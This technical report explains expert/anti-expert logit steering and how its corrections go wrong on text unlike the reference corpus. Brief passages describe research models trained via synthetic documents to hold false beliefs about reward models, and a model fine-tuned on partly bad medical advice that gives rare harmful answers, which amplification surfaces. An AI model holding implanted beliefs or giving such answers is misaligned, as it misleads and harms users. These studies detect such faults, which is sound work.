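# Expert and anti-expert steering on text unlike the reference models' training data

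## How expert and anti-expert steering works

Expert and anti-expert steering controls what a language model writes without changing the model. Two other models run alongside it, an expert trained on text with a wanted property and an anti-expert trained on text without it, and the difference between their predictions shifts the choice of each next word. The standard example is toxicity. In *DExperts*, Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) steered OpenAI's 2019 language model GPT-2 using one model trained on online comments that readers had marked as toxic and another trained on comments that no reader had marked.

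Suppose a clinic uses such a system to help write medical notes. A nurse types "Examination of the left" and the system has to supply the next word, or a patient writes to it in African American English. Neither text looks much like the comments used to train the two extra models, but the steering still computes a correction at every word, whether or not those models provide a sound basis for one.

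In this report, the base model is the model being steered. The reference models are the two models trained on comments: the expert, whose scores the method adds, and the anti-expert, whose scores it subtracts. The reference corpus is the text used to fine-tune them, and deployment text is the prompts and partial outputs that the system processes in use. A domain is a kind of text, distinguished by its source, topic, dialect, language or format.

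### Scores, probabilities and the steering rule

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the text so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}}$$

Token probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. Adding 1 to a single token's logit multiplies its odds against every other token by about 2.7.

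Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen body of text, which moves its probabilities towards that text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability the model gave to each actual next token. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to picking at random among 20 equally likely tokens at every step. Researchers often use the perplexity of steered output under a larger model as a rough measure of fluency. Liu and colleagues used GPT-2 XL as the larger model. The measure reflects the larger model's own biases, so good but unusual prose can score badly.

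Write $z$ for the base model's logits, $z^+$ for the expert's and $z^-$ for the anti-expert's. The DExperts rule is

$$\tilde P = \mathrm{softmax}\big(z + \alpha\,(z^+ - z^-)\big)$$

The bracketed term is the offset, and α is the steering strength. At α = 0, the base model runs unsteered. Liu and colleagues chose α = 2.0 for toxicity and ±3.2 for sentiment after examining how much fluency fell with each increase in control.

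An equivalent form shows more plainly what the offset does. Exponentiating the sum of logits gives a product, $e^{z} \cdot (e^{z^+}/e^{z^-})^{\alpha}$. Each exponentiated logit is the model's probability for that token times a constant, and the constant is the same for every token, so it disappears when softmax divides by the total. What remains is

$$\tilde P(v) \;\propto\; P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

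Steering multiplies each token's original probability by the ratio of the expert's probability to the anti-expert's, raised to the power α. If the expert gives a token four times the probability that the anti-expert does, α = 2 multiplies the token's weight by 16. If the two models give it the same probability, its weight doesn't change, even if both predictions are strange.

A model fine-tuned on comments learns their topics and style as well as their toxicity or lack of it. The method uses two reference models from the same domain so that the shared topics and style largely cancel in the ratio, leaving the difference in toxicity. Liu and colleagues give this as their reason for training the expert on non-toxic comments. In their sentiment experiments, which used film reviews as the reference corpus, text sampled directly from one of the experts, without this cancellation, tended to drift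 towards films whatever the prompt was about.

There is a second route to the same rule. Dekoninck, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Text Generation via Language Model Arithmetic*, looked for the distribution that minimises a weighted sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences from several given models. (The divergence $D(Q\|P)$ measures how far a distribution $Q$ departs from $P$.) They proved that the answer is a softmax over the weighted sum of the models' log-probabilities. With weights of 1, α and −α, that is DExperts, and so the steered distribution is the $Q$ that minimises

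$$D(Q\,\|\,P) + \alpha\,\big[D(Q\,\|\,P^+) - D(Q\,\|\,P^-)\big]$$

The first term keeps the output close to the base model's, and the bracket pulls it towards the expert and away from the anti-expert. The expression does not measure whether the reference models work well on the given text. In DExperts, α has the same value for a clinical note as for an online comment.

### One decoding step

All three models receive the same text, here "Examination of the left", and each computes logits over the same vocabulary. The system then discards the tokens that are unlikely under the base model alone. Top-k truncation keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens. Top-p truncation, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, and Liu and colleagues used it with p = 0.9. The system sets the logits of the discarded tokens to minus infinity,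 which makes their probabilities zero. After this truncation, it adds the offset, applies softmax and samples a token from the resulting distribution.

The numbers below are invented, with α = 2. They assume that "breast" turns up more often in toxic comments than in harmless ones.

| Next token | Base model | Expert | Anti-expert | Multiplier | After steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 1/16 | 0.06 |
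| lung | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1 | 0.62 |
| knee | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.31 |
| wing | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 1 | removed |

Both reference models predict political words such as "wing" after "the left" in a clinical text. This does no harm, because their predictions cancel and the base model already gave "wing" a negligible probability. But steering turns a correct clinical word from the base model's most likely choice into a rare one, because of a difference between the two kinds of comments the reference models were trained on.

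The chosen token then becomes part of the text from which all three models compute their next logits, so a bad choice remains in the context for every later correction. Running the extra models also slows generation. In Liu and colleagues' tests, GPT-2 Large took 0.094 seconds to generate a continuation of up to 20 tokens on its own, 0.186 seconds with small reference models and 0.334 seconds with large ones.

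Truncation has to come before the offset because ratios of tiny probabilities are unreliable. Suppose the base model gives a nonsense token a probability of 0.0005, the expert gives it one in a million, and the anti-expert gives it one in a hundred million. The expert-to-anti-expert ratio is 100, so the multiplier at α = 2 is 10,000, and without truncation the token would take about nine-tenths of the probability in the example above. Truncation stops the offset from bringing in tokens that are implausible under the base model, but the offset can still push down a good token, as happened to "breast". Truncation also limits what steering can repair, because if every token that survives it is objectionable, the offset can only reorder them.

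Expert and anti-expert steering acts on the model's output. Steering vectors instead add a direction to the model's internal activations partway through the computation, as Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Beyond Tokens*, a survey of decoding methods.

### Four relatives of the method

Several methods use nearly the same arithmetic but with different models as the expert and anti-expert. The choice of models determines what cancels in the offset and what remains.

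**Anti-expert only.** A developer may have examples of unwanted text and no matching set of wanted text. Liu and colleagues covered this case by letting the base model serve as its own expert. Putting $z$ in place of $z^+$ gives

$$\mathrm{softmax}\big((1+\alpha)\,z - \alpha z^-\big)$$

The offset now compares a general web model with a model of toxic comments, so the effect of domain no longer cancels out. As a result, the offset penalises whatever is typical of comments as well as whatever is toxic. Liu and colleagues found that this version produced less fluent and less varied text, which they attributed to the weaker contrast.

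**GeDi.** Krause, Gotmare and colleagues (2020), in *GeDi*, used a single reference model that takes a label at the start of its input, such as "positive" or "negative", and predicts text of that class. Running it once with the wanted label $c$ and once with the unwanted label $\bar c$ gives two likelihoods for the same text, and Bayes' rule turns them into a classifier:

$$P(c \mid x_{1:t}) = \frac{P(c)\prod_{j\le t} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c)}{\sum_{c' \in \{c,\bar c\}} P(c')\prod_{j\le t} P(x_j \mid x_{<j}, c')}$$

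GeDi computes this for every candidate next token $x_t$, raises the result to a power ω greater than 1, and multiplies the base model's probability by it. It also scales the likelihoods by the length of the text so that long passages do not dominate the calculation.

DExperts uses the ratio for the candidate token alone, whereas GeDi's classifier accumulates evidence over the whole sequence. Because a class probability cannot exceed 1, GeDi's multiplier can only lower a token's weight (others gain when the probabilities are rescaled), while the DExperts ratio has no upper limit. GeDi also filters out tokens that its classifier scores poorly, rather than tokens to which the base model assigns low probability, as DExperts does. In both methods, preferences common to both sides of the contrast cancel out. Krause and colleagues give the example of a model trained on film reviews, which favours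 words like "cinematic" under either label, so comparing the labels removes that preference.

*Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) scores each token by its log-probability under a large model minus its log-probability under a small one, on the grounds that small models are more prone to repetition and incoherence. Neither model needs fine-tuning, so there is no reference corpus.

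Their score also drops the factor $P(v)$ that DExperts keeps, and they describe two resulting problems. In one example, the nonsensical token "NetMessage" had a probability of about 3 in a billion under the large model and far less under the small one, which gave it the highest contrast of any token. Conversely, the second half of "unicorn" was nearly certain under both models and so scored close to zero. They therefore considered only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability under the large model. They call this threshold α, but it is unrelated to steering strength. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, rewrote the method in logits as $(1+\beta)\,s_e - \beta s_a$, where $s_e$ belongs to the stronger model and $s_a$ to the weaker. This has the same form as the anti-expert-only formula, but it subtracts the logits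 of a weak general model, whereas DExperts subtracts those of a model of unwanted text.

**Proxy-tuning.** Liu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, wanted the effect of fine-tuning a large model without paying for it. A tuned model's logits equal the untuned model's logits plus whatever difference the tuning made. Proxy-tuning borrows that difference from a smaller pair:

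$$\mathrm{softmax}\big(s_{\text{large}} + s_{\text{small, tuned}} - s_{\text{small, untuned}}\big)$$

The anti-expert is now the small model before tuning, and α is 1 unless the user chooses another value. The models must share a vocabulary, although later work has found ways around this requirement. For example, *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) combines the models' predictions byte by byte, and uses a pair of small OLMo 2 models to steer Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

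When one of the two small models is untuned, the offset carries everything that tuning taught the other, including its output format. This is often intended. When the tuned small model had learned to put the answer to a maths problem after four hash signs, the steered large model did so more than 99 per cent of the time. The formula has no truncation step and can reportedly lift even very unlikely tokens to the top. Deployers therefore cannot assume that every offset-based system has the DExperts guard described above.

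Researchers still use this arithmetic, though GPT-2 is long out of date. Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2025), in *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training*, steered a 32-billion-parameter model with the difference between a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model and its base version. An, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, ran GeDi and DExperts on Llama 3 models as baselines for a newer method. *Divergence Decoding* (2026) applies the ratio form to unlearning.

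### Which text has to match which

In the DExperts toxicity experiment, the base model and the reference models all started as GPT-2 models pretrained on WebText, OpenAI's collection of web pages. The reference models were then trained further on the reference corpus, which contained about 160,000 comments that at least half of the annotators had marked as toxic and 1.4 million that none had. The test prompts, which stood in for deployment text, came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection drawn from an open re-creation of WebText called OpenWebText. The prompts were therefore close to the pretraining data and less like the comments.

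Liu and colleagues note that the toxic comments in their reference corpus are out of domain for WebText, the pretraining data. This gap need not cause problems, since fine-tuning usually introduces a new kind of text. Zhang and colleagues worry about a different gap, between the outputs of the small reasoning model and those of the large model it guides. In the clinic, the relevant gap is between the reference corpus and the deployment text.

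Broader pretraining of the base model does not fix the mismatch between the reference models' training data and the text being steered. A base model pretrained on millions of clinical notes would still receive its corrections from two models fine-tuned on online comments. The reference models' own pretraining helps only in part. It may well include some medical prose, in which case each model's predictions on a clinical note will be reasonable, but steering uses only the difference between those predictions. In DExperts, an expert and anti-expert of the same size start as the same pretrained model, so any difference between them on a clinical note is a by-product of fine-tuning on comments.

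## Why the correction becomes unreliable on unfamiliar text

Some of what the reference models learn from fine-tuning on comments may still be useful on a clinical note, since a word that is an insult in a comment is often an insult elsewhere. Whether the correction helps depends on what remains after the system subtracts one reference model's prediction from the other's.

### What survives the subtraction

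It helps to think of each reference model's log-probability for a token as the sum of three parts. Shared content, $c$, covers what both models know about the text, such as grammar, topic and the usual style of online comments. The property part, $a$, reflects how typical the token is of non-toxic comments (for the expert) or toxic ones (for the anti-expert). Estimation error, $e$, is whatever the model gets wrong on this particular text. For a token $v$:

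$$\log P^+(v) = c(v) + a^+(v) + e^+(v)$$
$$\log P^-(v) = c(v) + a^-(v) + e^-(v)$$

Subtracting gives the offset, apart from a constant that is the same for every token and so has no effect:

$$\Delta(v) = \big[a^+(v) - a^-(v)\big] + \big[e^+(v) - e^-(v)\big]$$

The subtraction cancels the shared content and any error that both models make. If each model's error has standard deviation σ and the two errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the second bracket is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$. With σ = 1 and ρ = 0.9, the remaining error has a standard deviation of about 0.45. If the errors are uncorrelated, it is 1.41, which is larger than for either model alone. The steering rule then multiplies both brackets by α.

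This is a way of reasoning about the offset, not a theorem, because the three parts can't be observed in a model's output and could be divided differently. But parts of the argument have precedents. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) wanted to recognise DNA from bacteria that were missing from a model's training data. They found that the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its proportion of G and C bases, a background statistic that obscured more distinctive patterns. So they trained a second model on randomly mutated sequences, to capture only the background, and subtracted its log-likelihood from the first model's. The background cancels only if both models capture it equally well, an assumption Ren and colleagues state explicitly.

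*EpiCoDe* (2025) supplies the error term. It analyses contrastive decoding with models trained on too little data, and defines a model's error δ as the gap between its logits and those of a hypothetical optimal model. Subtracting a weak model from a strong one with strength λ leaves an error of

$$(1+\lambda)\,\delta_{\text{strong}} - \lambda\,\delta_{\text{weak}}$$

The variance of this expression depends on how strongly the two errors are correlated. Suppose that λ = 1 and the weak model's errors are twice as large as the strong model's. The errors cancel completely if they are perfectly correlated, but if they are independent, the result has eight times the variance of the strong model alone.

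### The offset can fade

On text far from the reference corpus, fine-tuning may have barely changed either reference model's predictions. In that case, both models predict roughly what their shared parent model would, so the offset is close to zero and the base model writes much as it would without steering. Its output stays fluent, but steering does little to reduce any toxicity.

There is some evidence that the effects of fine-tuning depend on the text in this way. In *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) compared the likelihood of a passage under a pretrained model with its likelihood under a fine-tuned version. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on posts from internet newsgroups and tested whether the ratio of the two likelihoods separated such posts from film reviews. The ratio scored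 1.000, where 1 is perfect separation and 0.5 is chance, while the likelihood alone scored 0.755. Fine-tuning had raised the probability of newsgroup posts far more than that of film reviews.

Fine-tuning can still affect a model's answers on unfamiliar text, however, as an example from the same paper shows. When MetaMath-7B, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to solve maths problems, was asked whether there are nuclear power plants in the United States, it calculated 60 per cent of 50 states and answered "30".

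In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) measured the difference in logits more directly. They ran a fine-tuned model and its parent on web text unrelated to the fine-tuning, subtracted the parent's logits from the fine-tuned model's, and counted which tokens most often had the largest increases. One of their models had learned false facts about baking cakes and about comments in Python code. Its promoted tokens included one cluster of baking words in English and Chinese, another of coding words, and a third of fragments in capital letters. The capitals came from the headings of the synthetic training documents, so part of the difference that persisted on unrelated text had nothing to do with the documents' subject matter.

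Other parts of the difference appeared only in the right context. Kocher and colleagues also examined a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer (reward models score a language model's outputs during training). One belief was that these models favour colour words in Spanish answers. Colour words appeared among the promoted tokens when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. The risk for a deployer is that the wanted property also fades outside its context, while some formatting quirk persists everywhere.

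These results probably overstate the problem for DExperts. Kocher and colleagues compared a tuned model with an untuned one, as proxy-tuning does, whereas two models tuned on comments would share many quirks, which would cancel when one model's outputs are subtracted from the other's. Kocher and colleagues also used narrow training sets. *Narrow finetuning leaves clearly readable traces*, a post on similar traces in models' internal activations, reports that mixing in unrelated chat data or using fewer training examples weakened them. The DExperts reference corpus is much broader than a set of documents about cakes, but it is still one kind of writing.

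### The offset can follow the wrong feature

Toxic comments differ from harmless ones in more than toxicity. They may be about different subjects, or use more slang and different spelling. Fine-tuning trains a model to predict the next token, so the model learns any of these differences that help it predict the comments. This may not matter much on text like the reference corpus, where these features tend to occur together with toxicity, but in other text they can occur without it. If the toxic comments contained a disproportionate amount of African American English, for example, the offset could penalise ordinary words in a harmless message that a patient wrote in that dialect.

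Research on reward models indicates how badly the correction can fail. An implicit reward is a response's log-probability under a tuned model minus its log-probability under a reference model, which is the same kind of quantity as the offset. An explicit reward model instead computes a score from the language model's internal representation of the response.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. They wrote four answers of each sort for training, then tested the models on paraphrases. Both kinds of model ranked the original answers perfectly. On the paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit models were right only about 2 per cent of the time, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

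Their explanation is that tokens compete. A training step that raises the score of one answer can lower the score of another with the same meaning, if the two use different words that would fit in the same places. Something similar could happen to an anti-expert. If one slur fills its training comments, fine-tuning makes that slur more likely, partly by taking probability from a rarer slur that would fit the same slot. The anti-expert may then give the rarer slur less probability than the expert does, and the offset would promote it.

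Razin and colleagues also ran more realistic tests with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the results were less simple. The figures are average accuracies in choosing the better of two responses.

| Training data | Test data | Implicit | Explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 64.6% | 75.2% |
| General chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 60.2% | 66.5% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 72.0% | 62.1% |
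| Maths | Similar maths | 97.2% | 97.1% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 51.5% | 98.8% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 51.7% | 50.5% |

The implicit score from chat training did better on maths and code than on chat, so a new domain does not always make the score unreliable. Yet the score from maths training fell almost to chance on a different set of maths problems. Predictions based only on whether the topic had changed would have been wrong in both cases, and the surface form of the text can matter more than its topic.

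For DExperts, Liu and colleagues trained two models to predict separate sets of comments, whereas Razin and colleagues trained one model to rank pairs of responses. Their experiments show that a log-ratio can come to depend on particular words and even reverse, but not how often this happens in steering.

Responses can be unfamiliar even when the prompts are not. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) includes a test that kept the prompts the same but took the responses from a different language model. The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit one in this test, and also when the prompts changed. Across five kinds of shift, accuracy dropped by 3 per cent on average and 7 per cent at most, much less than on Razin and colleagues' paraphrases. But unfamiliar responses affect every steered system, because its reference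 models were trained on comments written by people and, during each generation, mostly process text written by the base model.

### The reference models can differ in other ways

So far $c$ has been the same for both models, which is why it cancelled. If the expert and anti-expert differ in size or in the kind of text they learned from, the offset gains a further term:

$$\Delta(v) = \big[c^+(v) - c^-(v)\big] + \big[a^+(v) - a^-(v)\big] + \big[e^+(v) - e^-(v)\big]$$

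Contrastive decoding uses this term deliberately. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (2024) points out that its two models usually come from one family and learned from the same corpus, so they differ mainly in size. Subtracting the small model's logits then amounts to extrapolating towards a still larger model. In toxicity steering, a difference in size is unwanted because a large expert paired with a small anti-expert would promote whatever the large model predicts better, including rare technical words, even if it had nothing to do with toxicity.

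Liu and colleagues' anti-expert-only experiment shows that a mismatch in training text can make steering worse. With a matched pair of large reference models, the steered output had a perplexity of 32.4, compared with 25.5 for unsteered GPT-2. Replacing the expert with the base model raised perplexity to 52.0. It also raised toxicity. The most toxic of 25 continuations scored 0.352 on average, compared with 0.314 with the matched pair.

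A matched pair can still be much smaller than the base model, and a small model may not learn the same things from a corpus as a large one would. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained models of several sizes on ten different sets of text and compared how well they predicted six test sets. Training text that helped a 57-million-parameter model generally also helped a 760-million-parameter one, although the small model used 175 times less computing power. The relationship was weaker for the smallest models, of 40 million parameters, on two of the six test sets. These results are fairly reassuring about small reference models, though the study trained models from scratch and did not subtract one model's predictions from another's. Xie, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Black-Box Tuning of Large Language Models with Limited API Calls*, raise the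 separate concern that developers using proxy-tuning train the small model on its own, without regard to how its corrections will combine with the large model's predictions.

### A three-token example

Suppose the base model has three candidates for the next token, two harmless and one harmful, and all three remain after truncation. The ratios below are invented, and α = 2.

| Next token | Base model | P⁺/P⁻, familiar text | After steering | P⁺/P⁻, unfamiliar text | After steering |
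|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless A | 60% | 1 | 66.2% | 0.5 | 10.3% |
| Harmless B | 30% | 1 | 33.1% | 2 | 82.8% |
| Harmful | 10% | 0.25 | 0.7% | 1 | 6.9% |

On familiar text, the reference models assign similar probabilities to the harmless tokens, A and B, but different probabilities to the harmful one. Steering almost eliminates the harmful token and leaves A twice as likely as B, as before.

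On unfamiliar text, the reference models no longer assign different probabilities to the harmful token, so its ratio is 1 and its weight does not change. They do assign different probabilities to A and B, for some reason unrelated to harm. A's weight becomes 0.60 × 0.5² = 0.15 and B's becomes 0.30 × 2² = 1.20, so B goes from half as likely as A to eight times as likely.

The harmful token still falls from 10 to 6.9 per cent, but only because some of its probability has shifted to B. Measuring toxicity alone would make the correction look modestly successful. Lowering α to 1 would reduce the damage on unfamiliar text, giving 30, 60 and 10 per cent, but on familiar text it would leave the harmful token at 2.7 per cent instead of 0.7.

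### How α magnifies an error

The general rule for any two tokens $u$ and $v$ is

$$\frac{\tilde P(u)}{\tilde P(v)} = \frac{P(u)}{P(v)}\,\exp\big(\alpha\,[\Delta(u)-\Delta(v)]\big)$$

At α = 2, an error of 1 in the difference between two tokens' offsets multiplies the odds between those tokens by $e^2$, or about 7.4. At α = 3.2, which Liu and colleagues used for sentiment, the factor is about 25. An error of 2 at α = 2 raises the factor to about 55.

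This amplification has been an obstacle in work on faster decoding. *Decoupled Contrastive Decoding via Expert-Aligned Drafting* (2026) studies systems in which a small draft model proposes tokens for larger models to check. One design imitated the stronger and weaker models separately, then combined the results. Combining them multiplies any error in imitating the stronger model by 1 + α, and the design did not consistently beat drafts that imitated the stronger model alone. The final system applies contrast only when the larger models check the drafts.

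*Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses the same amplification to find a model's faults. The method subtracts the logits of a tuned model's predecessor from the tuned model's own, multiplies the difference by α, and adds the result to the tuned model's logits. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model on medical advice, 5 per cent of which was bad, then gave it an unrelated prompt from a woman who had had enough of her husband. The tuned model gave a harmful answer about once in 10,000 attempts, and amplification with an α of only 0.3 raised the rate to about once in 30.

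The same thing could happen to an expert whose reference corpus contains a small proportion of mislabelled comments, because α also amplifies what the expert learned from those comments. Goodfire also found that the right value of α depends on how far apart the two models are, and used α = 20 for a pair that had barely diverged. A deployer who chooses α on familiar text fits it to the size of the offsets on that text, so the same α steers harder if the offsets are larger on deployment text.

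### How errors build up over a passage

Because a bad choice stays in the context, even a low error rate matters in a long text. Suppose one steered choice in a hundred is badly wrong, independently of the others. Then about 18 per cent of 20-token continuations contain at least one bad choice. The figure rises to about 92 per cent for 256-token continuations, the length Li and colleagues used to test contrastive decoding. Liu and colleagues generated at most 20 tokens in their toxicity experiments, so their fluency scores don't measure fluency in long documents.

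Small errors can also add up over a passage if they are all in the same direction, whereas errors that vary at random from token to token partly cancel. For example, a message might have 20 places where the writer could use either a dialect form or a standard one. If the offset favours the standard form by 0.1 each time, then at α = 2 the odds at each place change by a factor of only 1.2, but the odds of 20 standard forms against 20 dialect forms change by a factor of about 55. This assumes that earlier choices do not affect later ones, though in practice a model tends to continue in the style it has begun.

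Truncating the base model's distribution before steering limits some of these errors. When the base model is nearly certain of the next token, truncation may leave only that token, and the offset then has no effect. Steering errors therefore affect the output when the base model is undecided. In the three-token example, a top-p threshold of 0.9 would have removed the harmful token before steering, because A and B account for 90 per cent of the probability. Steering would still have reversed the order of the two harmless tokens, leaving A at 11 per cent and B at 89.

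A stricter threshold leaves fewer tokens to choose from but does not make the offset more accurate. Li and colleagues' cut-off keeps only tokens with at least a tenth of the top token's probability. Even with that cut-off, an error of 1.15 in the difference between two tokens' offsets is enough, at α = 2, to lift the least likely surviving token above the most likely.

Truncation also cannot undo a bad choice once it is in the text. Suppose the base model would continue "Examination of the left" with "breast", but steering changes the word to "lung". The base model then predicts words that suit a lung examination, and these easily pass the threshold. The rest of the note may be fluent and free of harmful language but describe the wrong organ.

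## Choosing reference models, and where steering has carried over to new domains

A developer determines most of what an offset will contain before steering begins, when choosing the training text and the models. If the clinic's two reference models assign different probabilities to "breast", those choices are the cause.

### The property and the two corpora

The first choice is which property to contrast, and in practice the labels define it. For toxicity, Liu and colleagues left out every comment that only a minority of annotators had marked as toxic, so their offset reflects the difference between overt abuse and comments that nobody objected to. A clinic is probably concerned with something else, such as wording in its notes that belittles patients, and abusive online comments are a poor guide to that.

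The two corpora should match in source, subject, period, dialect, length and layout, apart from the property being steered, because taking the difference between the two models can cancel only what the corpora share. Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, built an unusually well-matched pair. They wanted Google's Gemma 3 27B to stop judging airlines by their old reputations when it picked stocks. They fine-tuned one 4-billion-parameter Gemma model on reports of two airlines' performance in 2014 to 2016 and another on reports from 2022 to 2024, then used the difference to steer the large model. Both sets of reports had the same subject and format, so the difference mostly reflected the change in the airlines' performance. Steering reduced the bias in the model's portfolios.

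The clinic could get close to this by taking real notes that contain the unwanted wording and asking clinicians to rewrite only that wording. "Breast" would then occur equally often in both corpora. But the models could learn little beyond the particular phrases the clinicians replaced, much as Razin and colleagues' implicit reward models failed on paraphrases, so the notes would need to contain the unwanted wording in many different forms.

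Training the expert and anti-expert on equal amounts of text is also the safer default. In the main toxicity experiment, the non-toxic corpus had about 92 million tokens and the toxic one about 10 million, and each model made one pass through its own corpus. The expert therefore had about nine times as much training, which may have moved it further from the parent model for reasons unrelated to toxicity. Liu and colleagues used equal amounts in a separate experiment on corpus size.

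### A common parent

The expert and anti-expert should start from the same pretrained model, at the same size, and go through the same kind of training. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Proxy OPD*, give an argument for subtracting the expert's own parent. Suppose a developer pushes the base model $P$ straight towards an expert $P^+$, with no anti-expert. If $P^-$ is the model from which the expert started, the push has two parts:

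$$\log\frac{P^+(v)}{P(v)} = \log\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)} + \log\frac{P^-(v)}{P(v)}$$

The first part is what the expert learned from its extra training. The second is the gap between the untuned base model and the expert's untuned parent. Because of this gap, even an expert that had learned nothing would pull the base model towards the parent's predictions. Steering with the first part alone avoids this.

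Fu and colleagues use the difference to train a large model, not to steer it during generation, but the two are closely related. For a fixed piece of text, the ideal result of their training is

$$P^*(v) \;\propto\; P(v)\left(\frac{P^+(v)}{P^-(v)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

where λ sets how firmly training holds the model to its starting point. This is the DExperts rule with α = 1/λ. When they used a 1.7-billion-parameter expert to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, transferring the difference beat imitating the expert by 8.3 points on maths and 3.4 on code.

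In *Rethinking Relative Policy Differences Transfer of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues, an overlapping team, tested which differences are worth transferring. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model with various expert and anti-expert pairs and averaged its accuracy over eight sets of competition maths problems. One pair consisted of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after reinforcement learning on maths, as the expert, and the same model before that training, as the anti-expert. This pair raised the larger model's score by 26.8 points. Pairs that differed only in size helped much less. Contrasting a 4-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter one added 3.4 points, and contrasting a 14-billion-parameter model with a 4-billion-parameter one added nothing.

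In the same experiments, however, the gain rose slightly, to 29.1 points, when Wu and colleagues replaced the expert's parent with Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller model from the previous generation. The offset then included the differences between the two model generations as well as the effect of the maths training. Those extra differences are welcome if the aim is a higher maths score, since almost anything that makes the model more like a strong expert will help. A toxicity offset is supposed to change only one property of the text, so there they are a drawback. I would therefore use a common parent to isolate a property, but I don't think a large effect requires one.

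### Coverage of deployment text

Even a well-matched pair can give poor corrections on text that neither model has seen. The formats covered in their training data can matter as much as the subject matter. Merchant and Levy describe a large model writing stock recommendations as a numbered list. After "1." the large model is about to name a company, while the small models may predict a ticker symbol or a bullet, so the offset there can be mostly noise. If only one of the small models predicts the large model's format, their difference over format does not cancel, and the output can become unstable.

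Merchant and Levy's small models also lost some ability to follow instructions during fine-tuning, so the researchers trained them on questions and answers that the larger model had generated. This also exposed the small models to the larger model's own writing.

Some evidence suggests that such coverage helps. Zhang and colleagues used a small reasoning model to steer the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-32B, and trained the small model further on 10,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions. The steered system scored 63.7 per cent on a set of competition maths problems when the pairs mixed solutions from the small and large models, and 58.8 per cent when the same number of pairs came from the small model alone.

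A clinic that wants to cover its deployment text would need notes from each specialty, messages from patients, the abbreviations and templates its staff use, and drafts written by the base model. It would also need examples with and without the unwanted property for each kind of text. If all the belittling wording came from patient messages and all the acceptable wording from doctors' notes, the offset would reflect the difference between how patients and doctors write.

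### From online comments to web text

DExperts gives good evidence that steering can work outside the reference corpus. Liu and colleagues trained the reference models on comments released by Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse. They then tested the steering on 10,000 non-toxic prompts from the web, generating 25 continuations of each. Jigsaw's Perspective API, an automatic classifier, scored every continuation for toxicity. In the table, toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or higher.

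| System | Toxicity probability | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unsteered | 0.520 | 25.45 |
| Non-toxic expert writing alone | 0.464 | 40.61 |
| GeDi | 0.217 | 60.03 |
| Anti-expert only | 0.191 | 52.02 |
| Matched pair, large models | 0.128 | 32.41 |
| Matched pair, small models | 0.118 | 38.20 |

The matched pair of large models cut toxicity probability by three-quarters and raised perplexity moderately. Neither model alone comes close to this result. On its own, the non-toxic expert generates text that is hardly less toxic than GPT-2's, so almost all of its value comes from cancelling part of the anti-expert's effect.

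Without the expert, toxicity and perplexity are both higher because the features typical of comments no longer cancel. The text is also less varied, as the number of distinct three-word sequences relative to text length drops from 0.85 to 0.73, but only to 0.84 with the pair of large models.

This comparison is not entirely fair to the anti-expert-only version, because Liu and colleagues ran it at α = 2.0, the value they had chosen for the pair. A smaller α would probably have restored some fluency but also let through more toxicity, on which this version already did worse, so the comparison still favors a matched pair.

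Human judgements are a useful check on the classifier, which has known faults. Both it and the training comments come from Jigsaw, so they may reflect the same idea of toxicity. For 120 of the prompts, crowd workers compared continuations from the steered and unsteered models. They rated the steered text less toxic 10 per cent more often than the reverse, and found the two equally fluent. The effect is real but looks much smaller than in the classifier's figures, partly because the workers compared single continuations of non-toxic prompts, most of which would be harmless anyway, while toxicity probability depends on the worst of 25 continuations.

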